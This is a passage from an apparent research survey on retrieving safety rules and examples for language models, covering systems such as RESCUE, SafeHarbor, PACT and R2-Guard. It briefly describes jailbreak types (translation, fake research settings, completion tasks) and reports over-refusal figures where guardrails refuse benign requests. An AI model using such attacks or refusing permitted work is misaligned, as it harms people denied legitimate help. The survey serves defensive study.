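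The right thresholds may be hard to find, though. Shi and Zhang varied them on a sample of 20 tasks and concluded that the overall trend was stable. Qwen's results support that conclusion, but Llama's score fell from 56.7 to 45.0 when the threshold for the likely cause rose from 0.75 to 0.85, below the 48.3 it scored without retrieval. Each task accounts for five points in a sample this small, so the test can't establish whether the thresholds are robust or fragile.

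### Which facets help

Shi and Zhang also tested every combination of facets on the full set of 94 tasks. The table gives SecurePass@1:

| Search uses | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No retrieval | 59.7 | 53.7 | 51.2 |
| Draft code | 57.1 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
| Function calls | 61.4 | 52.1 | 62.2 |
| Likely cause | 63.2 | 53.6 | 66.2 |
| Function calls and draft code | 62.7 | 53.4 | 63.8 |
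| Likely cause and draft code | 61.3 | 51.7 | 65.0 |
| Function calls and likely cause | 64.1 | 54.8 | 64.6 |
| All three | 65.6 | 56.2 | 64.8 |

Searching with all three facets worked best for DeepSeek and Llama. For Qwen, the likely cause alone scored 66.2, slightly better than the 64.8 for all three. The likely cause was the best single facet for every model. DeepSeek and Llama performed worse when searching with the draft code alone than with no retrieval, which suggests that code can look similar for reasons unrelated to security.

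Adding the draft code to the likely cause alone lowered the score for all three models, but adding it to the likely cause and the function calls together raised the score for all three. Voting could explain this, because a poor facet has as much influence as a good one when there are two, but mostly settles disagreements between the others when there are three. Most of these differences are only one or two tasks, so the pattern could be chance.

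The likely cause is the only facet that doesn't require a draft program, so a builder who needs fast answers could reasonably start with it and add the others only if tests on their own model show a benefit.

RuleWorld is further evidence that fusion doesn't always help. Yu, Cao and colleagues combined BM25 and embedding rankings with standard fusion, also using a constant of 60. With 10,000 rules in plain English, fusion placed 30% of the needed rules at the very top, compared with 37% for BM25 alone. But it placed 59% in the top 100, compared with 50% for BM25 and 46% for embeddings. Because fusion was better at producing a long list of candidates than at choosing the best few, a system that can show the model only three rules may need another step to reorder the list.

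### Three ways to search from the top down

A hierarchical search first chooses a part of the store and then looks for entries inside it. RESCUE ranks the types of weakness by function calls and likely cause, and keeps the top four. It then ranks the code examples within those types using all three facets. The model receives the top-ranked example along with the guidelines for its type. Since four is almost half of the nine Python types, the first step removes only the clearly irrelevant types, and the precise choice is made in the second.

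SafeHarbor, the store of rules for agents, compares the request with the centroid of each cluster. It selects the *k* closest clusters and takes the most similar leaf from each. Taking one leaf per cluster makes the retrieved rules more varied but sometimes less relevant, because if the two best leaves are in the same cluster, the model gets only one of them.

Centroids can also hide a good match. For a request with vector **z** and a cluster of *n* vectors **m**ⱼ with centroid **c**,

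**z** · **c** = (1/*n*) Σⱼ **z** · **m**ⱼ.

The request's similarity to a centroid is therefore its average similarity to the cluster's members. Suppose the two members of one cluster have similarities of 0.95 and 0.25 to the request, and the two members of another have 0.80 and 0.70. The averages are 0.60 and 0.75. With *k* = 1, the search selects the second cluster and misses the best match in the store, which is in the first. The problem is smaller when the members of each cluster are close together, or when the search keeps several clusters.

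In MENTOR, a language model searches the expert-written rule tree breadth-first, considering the rules on one level before going down to the next. It can recognise that a request about "market stability" may belong under fair competition even if their embeddings are not especially close. This takes more computation than comparing vectors because the model has to read the rules at each level.

Having a model navigate a hierarchy of rules predates MENTOR. In *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*, Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave models a library of rules for tasks such as arithmetic in unusual number bases. They grouped the rules under nested XML tags, which are labels that mark the start and end of a section. As it reasoned, the model wrote out the tags leading to the rule it needed, which helped it find the rule in a long prompt. The prompt still contained the whole library, so the hierarchy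 didn't make it any shorter.

### Hierarchical search against flat search

In RESCUE's tests, performance rose as the search went from admitting one type of weakness to four, then fell at five. Shi and Zhang suggest that admitting too few types can exclude the right one, while admitting too many brings back noise. Admitting every type would make the search flat, since the first step would exclude nothing. The best number depends on how many types the store has and how much they overlap.

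The SafeHarbor experiment mentioned earlier shows a much larger effect. Flattening the tree nearly halved refusals of harmful requests, quadrupled refusals of benign ones, and lowered the agent's average score on benign tasks from 49.4% to 36.2%.

Flat search alone probably doesn't explain all of this. Liu and colleagues also tested a standard retrieval system with the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. It refused 51.7% of harmful requests, close to the flattened SafeHarbor's 48.9%, but only 10.2% of benign ones, compared with 37.3% for the flattened SafeHarbor. This may be because SafeHarbor has a language model judge whether a request violates the retrieved prohibition. An irrelevant prohibition may cause few mistaken refusals when a model only reads it as context, but many when a model has to judge the request against it. If so, accurate retrieval matters most in systems that treat retrieved rules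 as grounds for refusal.

Liu and colleagues also compared the quality of what each system retrieved. A language model rated how well the entries matched the request on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Retrieval of three entries | Match (1–5) | Noise ratio | Time (milliseconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard flat retrieval | 1.87 | 78.1% | 11.8 |
| A-Mem | 2.97 | 43.5% | 31.7 |
| SafeHarbor's tree | 3.17 | 25.8% | 40.1 |

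Liu and colleagues credit the lower noise to the hierarchy, but they don't define the noise ratio or describe what the flat system stored. If it stored raw records of agent behaviour while SafeHarbor stored finished rules, the comparison would partly measure the effect of turning records into rules. A-Mem, which links its memories in a network, achieved about two-thirds of the noise reduction without SafeHarbor's tree. The experiment that flattened the tree is better evidence for the hierarchy because it changed only one part of the system.

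Speed isn't a good reason to build a tree for a store of this size. Comparing a request with several hundred vectors takes a computer almost no time, and the flat search was the fastest of the three. A hierarchy saves more work when a language model has to read the candidates. In the example tree with 780 rules, where every rule has five beneath it, the model reads only 20 rules to follow one branch to the bottom.

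### When the search takes a wrong turn

A search that follows one branch has to choose correctly at every level. If the chance of choosing correctly is *p* each time and the choices are independent, the chance of reaching the right rule after *L* levels is *p* raised to the power *L*:

| Correct choice at each level | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
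| 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% |

If a search chooses the right branch nine times out of ten at each level, and the choices are independent, it will miss the relevant rule about a third of the time in a tree with four levels. In practice they aren't independent, because a request that is confusing at the top is often confusing further down. Still, searching a deep tree requires very accurate choices, especially near the top, where the rules are most abstract and hardest to match to a concrete request.

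Keeping more than one branch reduces the risk, because the right branch could be kept even if the model ranked it second. In the tree of 780 rules, a model that kept the best two rules at every level would read five at the top and ten at each of the three levels below. That makes 35 in total, which is still a small part of the tree.

Another solution is to ignore the levels during the search. In *RAPTOR*, Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) built trees for answering questions about long documents, with passages at the bottom and increasingly broad summaries above them. They compared searching down the tree with ranking all the passages and summaries together. Ranking everything together gave better results on 20 documents from QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. They think this is because it can return whatever level of detail suits each question, while a search from the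 top returns a fixed mix of broad and specific text.

RAPTOR's result is compatible with SafeHarbor's because their upper nodes hold different things. RAPTOR's contain text that can answer a question, so searching all levels at once makes more useful text available. SafeHarbor's contain no guidance, so removing the levels leaves only a list of leaves. RAPTOR's result is more relevant to MENTOR, which has usable rules at every level. Anyone building a tree like MENTOR's should test a search across all levels before assuming that searching from the top down is better. That search could also keep each rule's links to its parents, so that a match on price-fixing still retrieves the principle of fair competition.

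### Limits that remain

An embedding search may be unable to retrieve some combinations of entries, however well the store is organised. Suppose each entry is represented by a two-dimensional vector of length 1, which is a point on a circle. The two points most similar to any request are next to each other on the circle. Ten stored entries form 45 pairs, but at most ten of those pairs are neighbours. If the relevant prohibition and exemption aren't neighbours, no request vector can retrieve exactly those two.

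Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove more generally that the length of the vectors limits which sets of documents a search can return as its top *k*. Longer vectors loosen this limit but don't remove it. Weller and colleagues also built a test with 50,000 short descriptions of what people like and questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two correct answers. The embedding models they tried found fewer than 20% of the answers in their top 100 results, while BM25 did far better.

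Most safety stores are small enough that the theoretical limit shouldn't affect them. Weller and colleagues optimised vectors directly for the task and estimated that 512 numbers per vector could handle every pair among roughly 500,000 documents. The poor results of real models are a more immediate concern. Using BM25 alongside embeddings helps with exact terms, and storing related entries together, as SafeHarbor does with prohibitions and exemptions, avoids some of the difficult combinations.

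Adding rules also makes it harder for the model to choose among them. Yu, Cao and colleagues put an entire pool of rules in the prompt, without retrieval, and Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from 45% with 100 rules to 30% with 1,000. Larger models had the same difficulty. With 1,000 rules, GPT-5.5 averaged 73% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 78%. In a separate test, three other models received only the rules they needed and answered 74% to 90% of questions correctly. They did worse with a full pool, so finding the rules was a large part of the problem, but perfect retrieval would still have left at least a tenth of the answers wrong.

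Questions that need several rules in sequence are even harder, because the next rule needed may become clear only after the model applies the previous one. DynaRule, the method proposed in the same paper, builds the search into the model's processing. It converts each rule into vectors that the model's attention mechanism can read directly. The model learns to produce a search marker whenever it needs another rule, and the system then replaces the current selection with rules that fit the reasoning so far.

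With 10,000 rules, DynaRule answered 57% of questions correctly. Two methods in which the same base model alternated between reasoning and ordinary searches answered 20% and 18% correctly. DynaRule had the advantage of being trained on this kind of question, and a stronger model might make better use of repeated searches. On plain-English questions, DynaRule's accuracy fell from 60% with two steps to 16% with three, because a mistake at one step misdirected the next search.

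DynaRule loses some of the convenience of an external store because it trains additional components and needs access to the model's internal workings, which most commercial services don't provide. Operators can still change the rules without retraining, but the model becomes somewhat less accurate. On rules absent from its training, DynaRule answered 50% of questions correctly, about seven percentage points lower than on the original set.

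## What examples add to written rules

Even when a search finds the right rule, the model has to decide whether the rule covers the request. A rule against fixing prices with competitors doesn't settle whether two franchisees of the same chain are competitors. A stored example can settle that case, but the model has to identify which features of the example mattered, and it may reuse the example's answer for a new request that only sounds similar.

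### The argument from precedent

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares rules to statutes and examples to precedents, which show how courts applied the statutes. It describes an instructor who wants a class exercise in which students attack a simple website the instructor hosts. A model following the rule "refuse all cyberattack generation" would probably decline. A better decision depends on whether the target is a controlled teaching site and whether the code would also work against real systems. Jin and colleagues argue that examples convey this kind of judgment better than a list of rules.

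The idea is older than their paper. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposed applying case-based reasoning to AI alignment, which means solving a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar old one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a judge as starting with statutes or constitutions and then studying precedents for the patterns behind them. A precedent can work as both an example and a rule, which is a reason to store cases alongside written rules instead of replacing the rules with cases.

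The main objection is that any two requests are alike in some ways and different in others, so a precedent is useful only with a rule about which similarities count. Suppose the store contains a refusal to help a manager match a rival's prices, and another manager asks for help matching prices across the company's own branches. Because the requests share most of their words, an embedding search would probably rank the old case highly. The refusal doesn't apply to the new request because it depended on the two parties being competitors, and recording that reason in the store would add a rule to the example.

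Courts partly solve this problem by publishing reasons with their decisions, but many example stores keep only the request and the answer. Precedents also help less with unfamiliar cases. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, values play a greater role when a new case differs in important ways from earlier ones, so even a large collection of cases needs some general principles.

### Safe examples against new attacks

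When a new jailbreak appears, a developer can add a few examples of refused attacks to the store before anyone has worked out a rule. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, using three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). Their store began with 50,000 plainly worded harmful requests, each with a refusal. For every new type of attack, they added 100 disguised requests with automatically generated safe answers. The system adds the entries most similar to a user's message, usually four, to the prompt.

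The attacks disguised harmful requests in different ways. One translated them into another language, one claimed to come from a protected research setting, and one hid them inside a piece of writing or code for the model to complete. The table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of attacks that produced a harmful answer, averaged over the three models:

| Defence | Translation | Research setting | Completion task |
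| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.3 | 53.4 | 58.3 |
| Self-reminder | 4.0 | 39.5 | 30.0 |
| Fixed examples | 1.7 | 40.8 | 20.3 |
| Retrieved examples | 0.0 | 20.4 | 9.7 |

Retrieval mattered because examples of one attack gave little protection against another. When Chen, Wei and colleagues defended against the research-setting attack with fixed examples of the completion attack, 42.5% of attempts still succeeded, about the same as with ordinary fixed examples. With retrieved examples, the research-setting attack succeeded 10.2% of the time against Llama and 32.6% against Qwen.

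Adding examples beyond the second helped only slightly against the harder attacks. In a test on the research-setting and completion attacks, the average success rate was 18.5% with two retrieved examples, 17.6% with three and 16.2% with four. An earlier pilot experiment had suggested that four examples of an attack are enough to bring the average below 10%. Most of the difference probably comes from the translation attack, which the pilot included and the examples stopped completely.

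The search worked well for the research-setting and completion attacks, where 8 to 16 new examples were enough for nearly all of the top four results to be of the right type, even in a store of 50,000. It was less accurate for translation. Chen, Wei and colleagues attribute this to multilingual requests already in the store.

The search can reliably find 16 entries among 50,000, which is surprising given how badly searches matched questions to abstract rules in RuleWorld. It probably works because attacks of one type share a template. In the paper's example of the completion attack, the retrieved entries open with the same sentences as the user's message. The search matches the wording that disguises the request, which is what's needed to defend against a known attack. But someone who wants to complete a harmless document might use the same sentences, and the model would then be given four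 refusals as a guide.

Chen, Wei and colleagues measured the effect on harmless requests with HumanEval (programming tasks), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects). The average score rose from 64.4% to 68.0% on HumanEval, fell from 70.3% to 69.1% on GSM8K and stayed at 63.3% on MMLU. Retrieved refusals therefore don't seem to damage ordinary work. But few of these questions resemble an attack, and the paper didn't test for over-refusal, which would require harmless requests written in the style of each attack. Every entry in the store is a harmful request with a safe response, so the search can't return a harmless example.

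The system also adds some delay. Answering the MMLU questions took 81.4 seconds with four retrieved examples and 48.9 seconds without them. The embedding model needed 29 GB of graphics memory, almost as much as the model that wrote the answers. A smaller embedding model might be enough if the task is mostly recognising templates, though the paper doesn't test one.

### Classifiers that learn from a store of examples

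A guardrail can use the same method to label requests, leaving another component to decide how to respond. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), built at Meta, classifies requests to image generators. Each entry in its store has a request, a safe or unsafe label, and a short explanation. For every new request, the system retrieves the two most similar safe entries and the two most similar unsafe ones. A fine-tuned Llama-3-8B then estimates the probability that the request is unsafe. Because the model receives both kinds of example, a superficial match with a prohibited request doesn't automatically push it towards an unsafe label.

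The classifier scored only 0.229 on I2P++, a dataset unlike its training data. A score of 1 means that it ranks every unsafe request above every safe one. The score rose to 0.791 after Chen, Shen and colleagues added 1,691 examples to the store without retraining the model. They also averaged the score over the original requests and versions with typing errors, extra spaces and similar changes. This average rose from 0.235 to 0.501 with the first 212 examples and to 0.677 with the full set, so the first 212 provided more than half of the gain.

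The classifier may have learned less about harm from the examples than its improvement on I2P++ suggests. Some of the new entries came from another portion of the same dataset, whose unsafe requests are prompts written for image generators and whose safe ones are captions from a collection of photographs. The two differ in style as well as content, so the classifier could get the right label from the nearest examples by style alone, without learning anything new about what is dangerous.

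Chen, Shen and colleagues also tested how closely the classifier follows its examples by swapping all the labels in the store and removing the explanations. The classifier then changed its verdict on more than 99% of the safe requests, calling them unsafe, but on only 12% of the unsafe ones. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama 3's earlier safety training. The classifier's resistance to calling unsafe requests safe is useful if someone corrupts the store. But because examples make it stricter much more effectively than they make it more permissive, adding safe examples may not be enough to correct over-refusal.

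A store can also keep the examples inside the policy. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) describes a hate speech classifier that retrieves passages from a written policy containing definitions, explanations, examples and edge cases. The classifier decides whether a post violates that policy, which is a narrower question than whether the post is hateful in general. Presenting a definition with its examples gives the model some indication of why each example was included.

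### Measuring rules and examples separately

RESCUE gives the model both guidelines and a code example. Shi and Zhang tested a version without the guidelines. The share of correct and secure programs (SecurePass@1) fell by 2.3 points for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, 0.9 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 4.8 for Llama3.1-8B:

| Model | Neither | Guidelines only | Example only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
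| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 59.7 | Not tested | 63.3 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 51.2 | Not tested | 63.9 | 64.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 53.7 | Not tested | 51.4 | 56.2 |

Qwen got almost the whole improvement from the example alone. Llama did slightly worse with the example alone than with no help, and the example helped it only when combined with the guidelines. Llama may have had more trouble identifying which part of the example to imitate, though a difference of two points is small on a benchmark of 94 tasks.

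None of Shi and Zhang's five variants removes the examples and keeps the guidelines, so the results don't show that examples matter more than rules. If Qwen had scored 64 with guidelines alone, the examples would have added as little as the guidelines did, and either could have replaced the other, whereas a score of 52 would have meant that the examples accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The search in the examples-only variant also seems to have kept using the written causes of each weakness, so written knowledge may have helped to choose the examples.

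Jin and colleagues compare rules with cases more directly. In one condition, models received a detailed policy covering twelve categories of hazard. In the other, they received a very short policy, such as an instruction to respect social norms and the law, together with illustrative cases. The table gives attack success rates for an attack that repeatedly rewrites a harmful request until the model answers it:

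| Model | No guidance | Detailed rules | Short rules and cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 44.4 | 78.3 | 72.2 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 33.6 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| Deepthought-8B | 84.0 | 55.8 | 48.4 |

Cases worked better than detailed rules for every model, and did so again under a second attack that gives a false justification for the request. But both kinds of guidance made the LLaMA models much easier to attack than they were with no guidance. Only Deepthought, which reasons before it answers, became safer. The instruction to write out an analysis may have harmed the LLaMA models more than either kind of guidance helped them. Cases also had a modest advantage when Jin and colleagues used the guided answers as training data.

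Jin and colleagues suggest that a long list makes models overlook hazards that aren't on it. Their example doesn't fit this explanation well. LLaMA-3-8B classified a request about the methods of professional killers as breaking none of the rules and answered it, even though violent crime was the first hazard on the list. The policy also exempted educational discussion, and the model labeled its answer educational, so it may have misapplied the exemption.

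The experiment can't isolate the effect of the cases, because the two prompts also differ in length and instructions. The detailed version had an instruction to cite the relevant parts of the policy, while the short version had one to consider norms and law. A fair test would try both policies with and without the same cases.

### Turning cases into a guideline

Cases can also be the raw material for a rule. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, present SGASA, in which a model studies a small set of harmful requests and harmless lookalikes and writes a guideline that separates them. The process has four steps:

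1. The model generates more requests of both kinds and keeps those whose label it confirms in repeated checks.
2. It writes a first guideline. The prompt tells it to base the distinction on the user's intent, whether there is a real target, and whether the answer would enable someone to act. It must not rely on wording copied from the examples.
3. It applies the guideline to 100 requests of each kind, then rewrites it using up to eight harmful requests that it answered and eight harmless ones that it refused. It does this four times.
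4. It scores all five versions on a separate set of requests and keeps the best.

The second step adds a rule for deciding which precedents are relevant, which a collection of precedents lacks on its own. The third step uses mistakes in both directions to check whether that rule works.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared the guideline with examples placed directly in the prompt and with a fixed prompt based on OpenAI's usage policies. They used two collections of disguised requests, WildJailbreak and MaliciousEducator. The scores below average the percentage of harmful requests handled safely and the percentage of harmless ones not refused. They tried two sets of examples, and the table shows the better one each time:

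| Model and test | No guidance | Examples | Fixed policy | SGASA guideline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, WildJailbreak | 70.7 | 79.3 | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MaliciousEducator | 56.7 | 71.1 | 80.0 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, WildJailbreak | 72.6 | 84.8 | 89.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, MaliciousEducator | 53.3 | 91.1 | 83.3 | 96.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, WildJailbreak | 74.3 | 84.5 | 92.8 | 94.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, MaliciousEducator | 48.9 | 74.4 | 87.8 | 94.4 |

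Here written guidance usually beat examples, the opposite of what Jin and colleagues found. SGASA's guideline had an advantage because the model revised it for the type of attack in the test, but the fixed policy, which wasn't revised this way, also beat the examples in five of the six comparisons. The results may conflict because the Qwen3 models are newer and trained to reason, which could make them better than LLaMA-3 at applying a written policy. Neither study tested a detailed policy together with cases, so it is unclear whether the combination would beat either one alone.

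The examples also produced the kind of over-refusal that copying would cause. On MaliciousEducator, a hand-picked set of examples raised Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on harmless requests from 0% to 33.3%, and Qwen3-14B's from 4.4% to 28.9%. Qwen3-8B's rate rose by only about four points. With their own guidelines, the two larger models refused none of these requests. The test is small, but the increases for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B are unlikely to be due to chance.

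A written guideline is also easier to correct than a set of examples, because a person can read it and find the mistake. Qwen3-4B's guideline for WildJailbreak called for normal responses to clearly fictional requests, which an attacker could easily exploit by presenting a harmful request as fiction. Qwen3-8B's guideline required the model to refuse help with exploiting systems even in fiction. Qwen3-4B could follow a better guideline than the one it wrote. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave it Qwen3-8B's guideline, its score rose from 77.6 to 92.8, higher than with the fixed policy.

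## Combining rules, exceptions and priorities

A clear guideline can still conflict with another that covers the same request. Suppose the manager who asked about coordinating prices now wants a sample conversation for compliance training, in which two rival sales managers agree on prices "to ensure market stability". Of the three matching entries in the store, the principle of fair competition and the rule against price-fixing count against answering, and the exemption for compliance training counts in favour. The search has found all the relevant entries, but the system still needs a way to resolve the conflict between them.

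### Three ways to settle the price request

One option is to give the more specific rule priority, as courts often do. The rule on price-fixing then overrides the principle of fair competition because it covers only some of the same cases. Whether the exemption overrides the prohibition depends on its wording. An exemption for "training material about price-fixing" is narrower than the prohibition, so the system answers. An exemption for "compliance training on any subject" covers more subjects than the prohibition but applies only to training, so neither rule is more specific. An entry's level in the tree is a poor measure of specificity, because experts may file rules of similar breadth at different depths.

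Another option is to rank the types of entry in a fixed order. If prohibitions rank above exemptions, the system refuses even in the cases the exemption was meant for. If exemptions rank first, the system answers in those cases, but it also answers someone who wants a message to send to a real competitor and falsely says it is for training.

The system can also give the model all three entries and let it weigh them. The model could then consider whether the companies are invented and whether anyone could use the text to fix real prices. When this works, it handles both requests best. But the outcome may change with the phrasing, and nobody can predict it from the rules alone.

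| Scheme | Training dialogue between invented firms | Message to a real rival, described as training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specific beats general, with a narrow exemption | Answers | Answers if the label is enough to meet the exemption |
| Prohibitions rank first | Refuses | Refuses |
| Exemptions rank first | Answers | Answers |
| Model weighs all three | Probably answers | Probably refuses |

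### Pairing each prohibition with an exemption

SafeHarbor avoids some of these conflicts by pairing exemptions with prohibitions on the same subject. A language model then judges whether the prohibition or the exemption applies to the request.

Liu and colleagues tested the exemptions by removing them. With Qwen2.5-7B, refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.2% to 94.3%, while refusals of benign ones rose from 9.1% to 25.0%. The agent's average score on benign tasks fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. With the exemptions, the agent therefore refuses about five fewer of every hundred harmful requests and about 16 fewer of every hundred benign ones. If the two kinds of request were equally common, the exemptions would be worth having unless one missed harmful request was at least three times as bad as one unnecessary refusal, as an operator of a payment system might reasonably think.

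The model's judgment matters too. When Liu and colleagues removed the judgment step, refusals of harmful requests fell to 67.6%, although refusals of benign ones also fell slightly, to 6.4%.

Exemptions don't remove all the over-refusal that prohibitions cause. Qwen3-32B refused 1.1% of benign requests on its own and 17.6% with the full SafeHarbor system, and its score on benign tasks fell from 82.1% to 65.7%. Its refusals of harmful requests rose from 40.8% to 94.3%. GPT-5 changed less, with refusals rising from 2.8% to 5.6% on benign requests and from 69.3% to 84.9% on harmful ones. The ablation covers only one small model, so it is unclear how much the exemptions help these stronger models.

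### A floor that deployers cannot change

A pair of rules settles a conflict within one subject, but it doesn't determine whose policy takes priority when the company that built a model and the company that deploys it disagree. *Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun et al., 2026) addresses this with PACT, a version of Qwen3-8B with two tiers of policy. The global policy covers critical risks such as child sexual exploitation, terrorism and chemical weapons. Deployers can't edit it because it is part of the model's weights. The user policy goes in the prompt, where a deployer can define further risk categories and choose whether the model should comply, guide the user towards something safer, or reject the request in each category.

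PACT handles a request in this order:

1. The model checks the request against the global policy and writes down any risk it finds.
2. If there is a global risk, the model guides or rejects and skips the user policy. Compliance is not an option at this tier.
3. Otherwise, it checks the user policy and takes the action assigned to the matching category.
4. If several categories match and call for different actions, a preset order of priority decides.

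Assuming the global policy doesn't cover price coordination, a law school could set that topic to "comply" and get the training dialogue, while a retailer could set it to "guide". Neither could use a user policy to get instructions for a nerve agent.

The ranking is fixed only between the two tiers, so deployers keep control over everything in the lower one. Deciding what belongs in each tier is difficult, and Si and colleagues acknowledge that some risks fall in a grey area between them.

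The floor also isn't guaranteed to hold, because the model learned the order of the steps from training examples and no separate program stops it at step 2. In some of those examples, a deployer tries to set a global risk to "comply" and the model rejects the request anyway. Si and colleagues checked requests that the deployer's policy allowed but that PACT flagged as global risks. The answers were safe 99.4% of the time on their own test and 83.3% on CoSApien, a set of requests from five deployment scenarios. Only about 7% of requests triggered the global policy, which would be about a dozen on CoSApien, so the 83.3% figure is rough. But even a few unsafe answers are a problem for a rule that nobody should be able to override.

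The evidence for the user tier is stronger. Si and colleagues wrote five risk categories that PACT had not seen in training and randomly set each request's category to "comply" or "guide". Their score multiplies each answer's helpfulness, from 0 to 1, by +1 if the answer is safe and −1 if it is unsafe. PACT averaged 0.557, compared with 0.425 for the best of the other models, gpt-oss-20b. All of PACT's advantage came from requests set to "comply", where it scored 0.885 and gpt-oss-20b scored 0.541. PACT did worse than gpt-oss-20b on requests set to "guide", scoring 0.228 against 0.309. The test probably favors PACT, because the in-house model used for the test also wrote many of PACT's training requests.

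Writing down the risk and the action before answering seems to be essential. A version of PACT trained without those steps scored 0.234 on the same test. It was slightly more helpful on general safety tests but less safe. The written steps also let a developer see whether an error came from the wrong category or the wrong action. However, a mistake in the first step carries through to the answer, and an attacker could try to manipulate the label.

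### Adding up rules by weight

A ranking resolves every conflict between two tiers the same way, however doubtful it is that a rule matches the case. Weighted rules can take this uncertainty into account. *R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2025) uses them in a guardrail that estimates the probability that a text is unsafe. Existing classifiers first score the text for each risk category and for being unsafe overall. The system then adjusts these scores with 52 logical rules, of which 35 are direct, such as "self-harm implies unsafe", and 17 are indirect and connect categories, such as "self-harm instructions imply self-harm".

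The rules and scores meet in a Markov logic network, which considers every possible combination of true and false for the categories and the final verdict. Each combination is called a possible world. A world μ gets the value

*F*(μ) = ∏ᵢ [*p*ᵢμᵢ + (1 − *p*ᵢ)(1 − μᵢ)] × exp(Σₖ *w*ₖ *I*ₖ(μ)).

Here *p*ᵢ is the classifiers' score for statement *i*, and μᵢ is 1 if the statement is true in that world and 0 if false. The first part multiplies the probabilities of all the statements as if they were independent. In the second part, *w*ₖ is the weight of rule *k*, and *I*ₖ(μ) is 1 if the world obeys the rule and 0 otherwise. The probability that the text is unsafe is the total value of the worlds in which it is unsafe, divided by the total value of all worlds.

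Suppose the classifiers give a text a score of 0.4 for each of two invented categories, price-fixing and unfair competition, and 0.4 for being unsafe. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would let it through. There are three rules: price-fixing implies unfair competition, price-fixing implies unsafe, and unfair competition implies unsafe. Each has a weight of 5.57, the average that Kang and Li report for their learned rules, so each broken rule divides a world's value by exp(5.57), or about 262.

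| Price-fixing | Unfair competition | Unsafe | Product of probabilities | Rules broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | No | 0.216 | 0 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.144 | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.144 | 1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.096 | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.144 | 2 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.096 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.096 | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.064 | 0 |

The worlds that break a rule now have almost no weight. Among the rest, the unsafe worlds total 0.304 and the safe one has 0.216, so the probability of unsafe is 0.304 / 0.520, or about 0.58. Three scores that are each below the threshold therefore produce a combined probability above it. Kang and Li show the same effect with a text about self-harm and sex, where the rules raise the probability from 0.48 to 0.63. Without the rule connecting the two categories, the result in the pricing example would be 0.65, because the system would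 treat two overlapping warnings as separate evidence.

Those connecting rules account for most of the improvement in Kang and Li's tests. On a ranking score with a maximum of 1, taking the highest category score gave an average of 0.833 over six datasets. Direct rules raised it to 0.841, and adding the indirect rules raised it to 0.882. The exact weights mattered much less. On one dataset, giving all rules the same weight worked about as well as learning the weights, for any value tried from 5 to 1,000, a range in which the rules are close to absolute.

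R2-Guard's direct rules all imply "unsafe", so it has no exemptions in the sense used here. The formula could accommodate one, such as "compliance training implies not unsafe", but to override overlapping prohibitions, the exemption would have to carry more weight than all of them together. Suppose the classifiers are certain that a request involves price-fixing, unfair competition and training, and again give it a 0.4 probability of being unsafe. Calling it safe breaks two rules and calling it unsafe breaks only the exemption, so with equal weights the probability of unsafe is over 99%.

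Logical rules also become slower to apply as categories are added, because each new category doubles the number of worlds. Kang and Li process loosely related groups of categories one after another, which cuts the computing time to about 6% with the same accuracy. Someone also has to write the rules in logical form. According to Kang and Li, the system can't handle rules about the order of events, such as a ban on collecting data until a lawyer has approved it.

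### Leaving the decision to the model

Rules placed in the prompt don't need logical notation, and the model can apply conditions that a formula can't express. *SafePyramid*, the benchmark for guardrails with custom policies, tests how well models follow rules given this way. Each model reads a policy and a conversation between a user and a chatbot, and must list every rule that the chatbot broke. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including privacy, fraud and specialised advice. Each conversation comes with three policies, one for each level of difficulty.

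At the first level, the model can judge each rule separately. About half of the rules are distractors, which concern the topic of the conversation but which the chatbot did nothing to break. The others are decisive rules, where there is enough evidence in the conversation to tell whether the chatbot complied.

The second level adds exceptions and conditional rules, which can change the result for another rule. One conversation about collecting a person's social media posts includes all four types:

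| Type of rule | What it covers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisive | Guidance on using the posts must come with a note that it isn't legal advice | Broken, because the chatbot left out the note |
| Distractor | The chatbot must not recommend publishing someone's exact location | Not broken, although the user mentioned location data |
| Exception | Deadline pressure waives an ordinary rule, but the chatbot must tell the user to stop until lawyers approve | The ordinary rule no longer applies, but the chatbot broke the exception's own requirement |
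| Conditional | A research purpose combined with location data requires written consent | A rule that the chatbot had otherwise followed now counts as broken |

The third level rewrites the policy in an invented framework with new concepts and terms. This prevents a model from relying on what it already knows about safety and simulates an organisation that introduces its own definitions. Policies average 16 rules at the first level, 29 at the second and 33 at the third, and the chatbot breaks five to seven of them on average.

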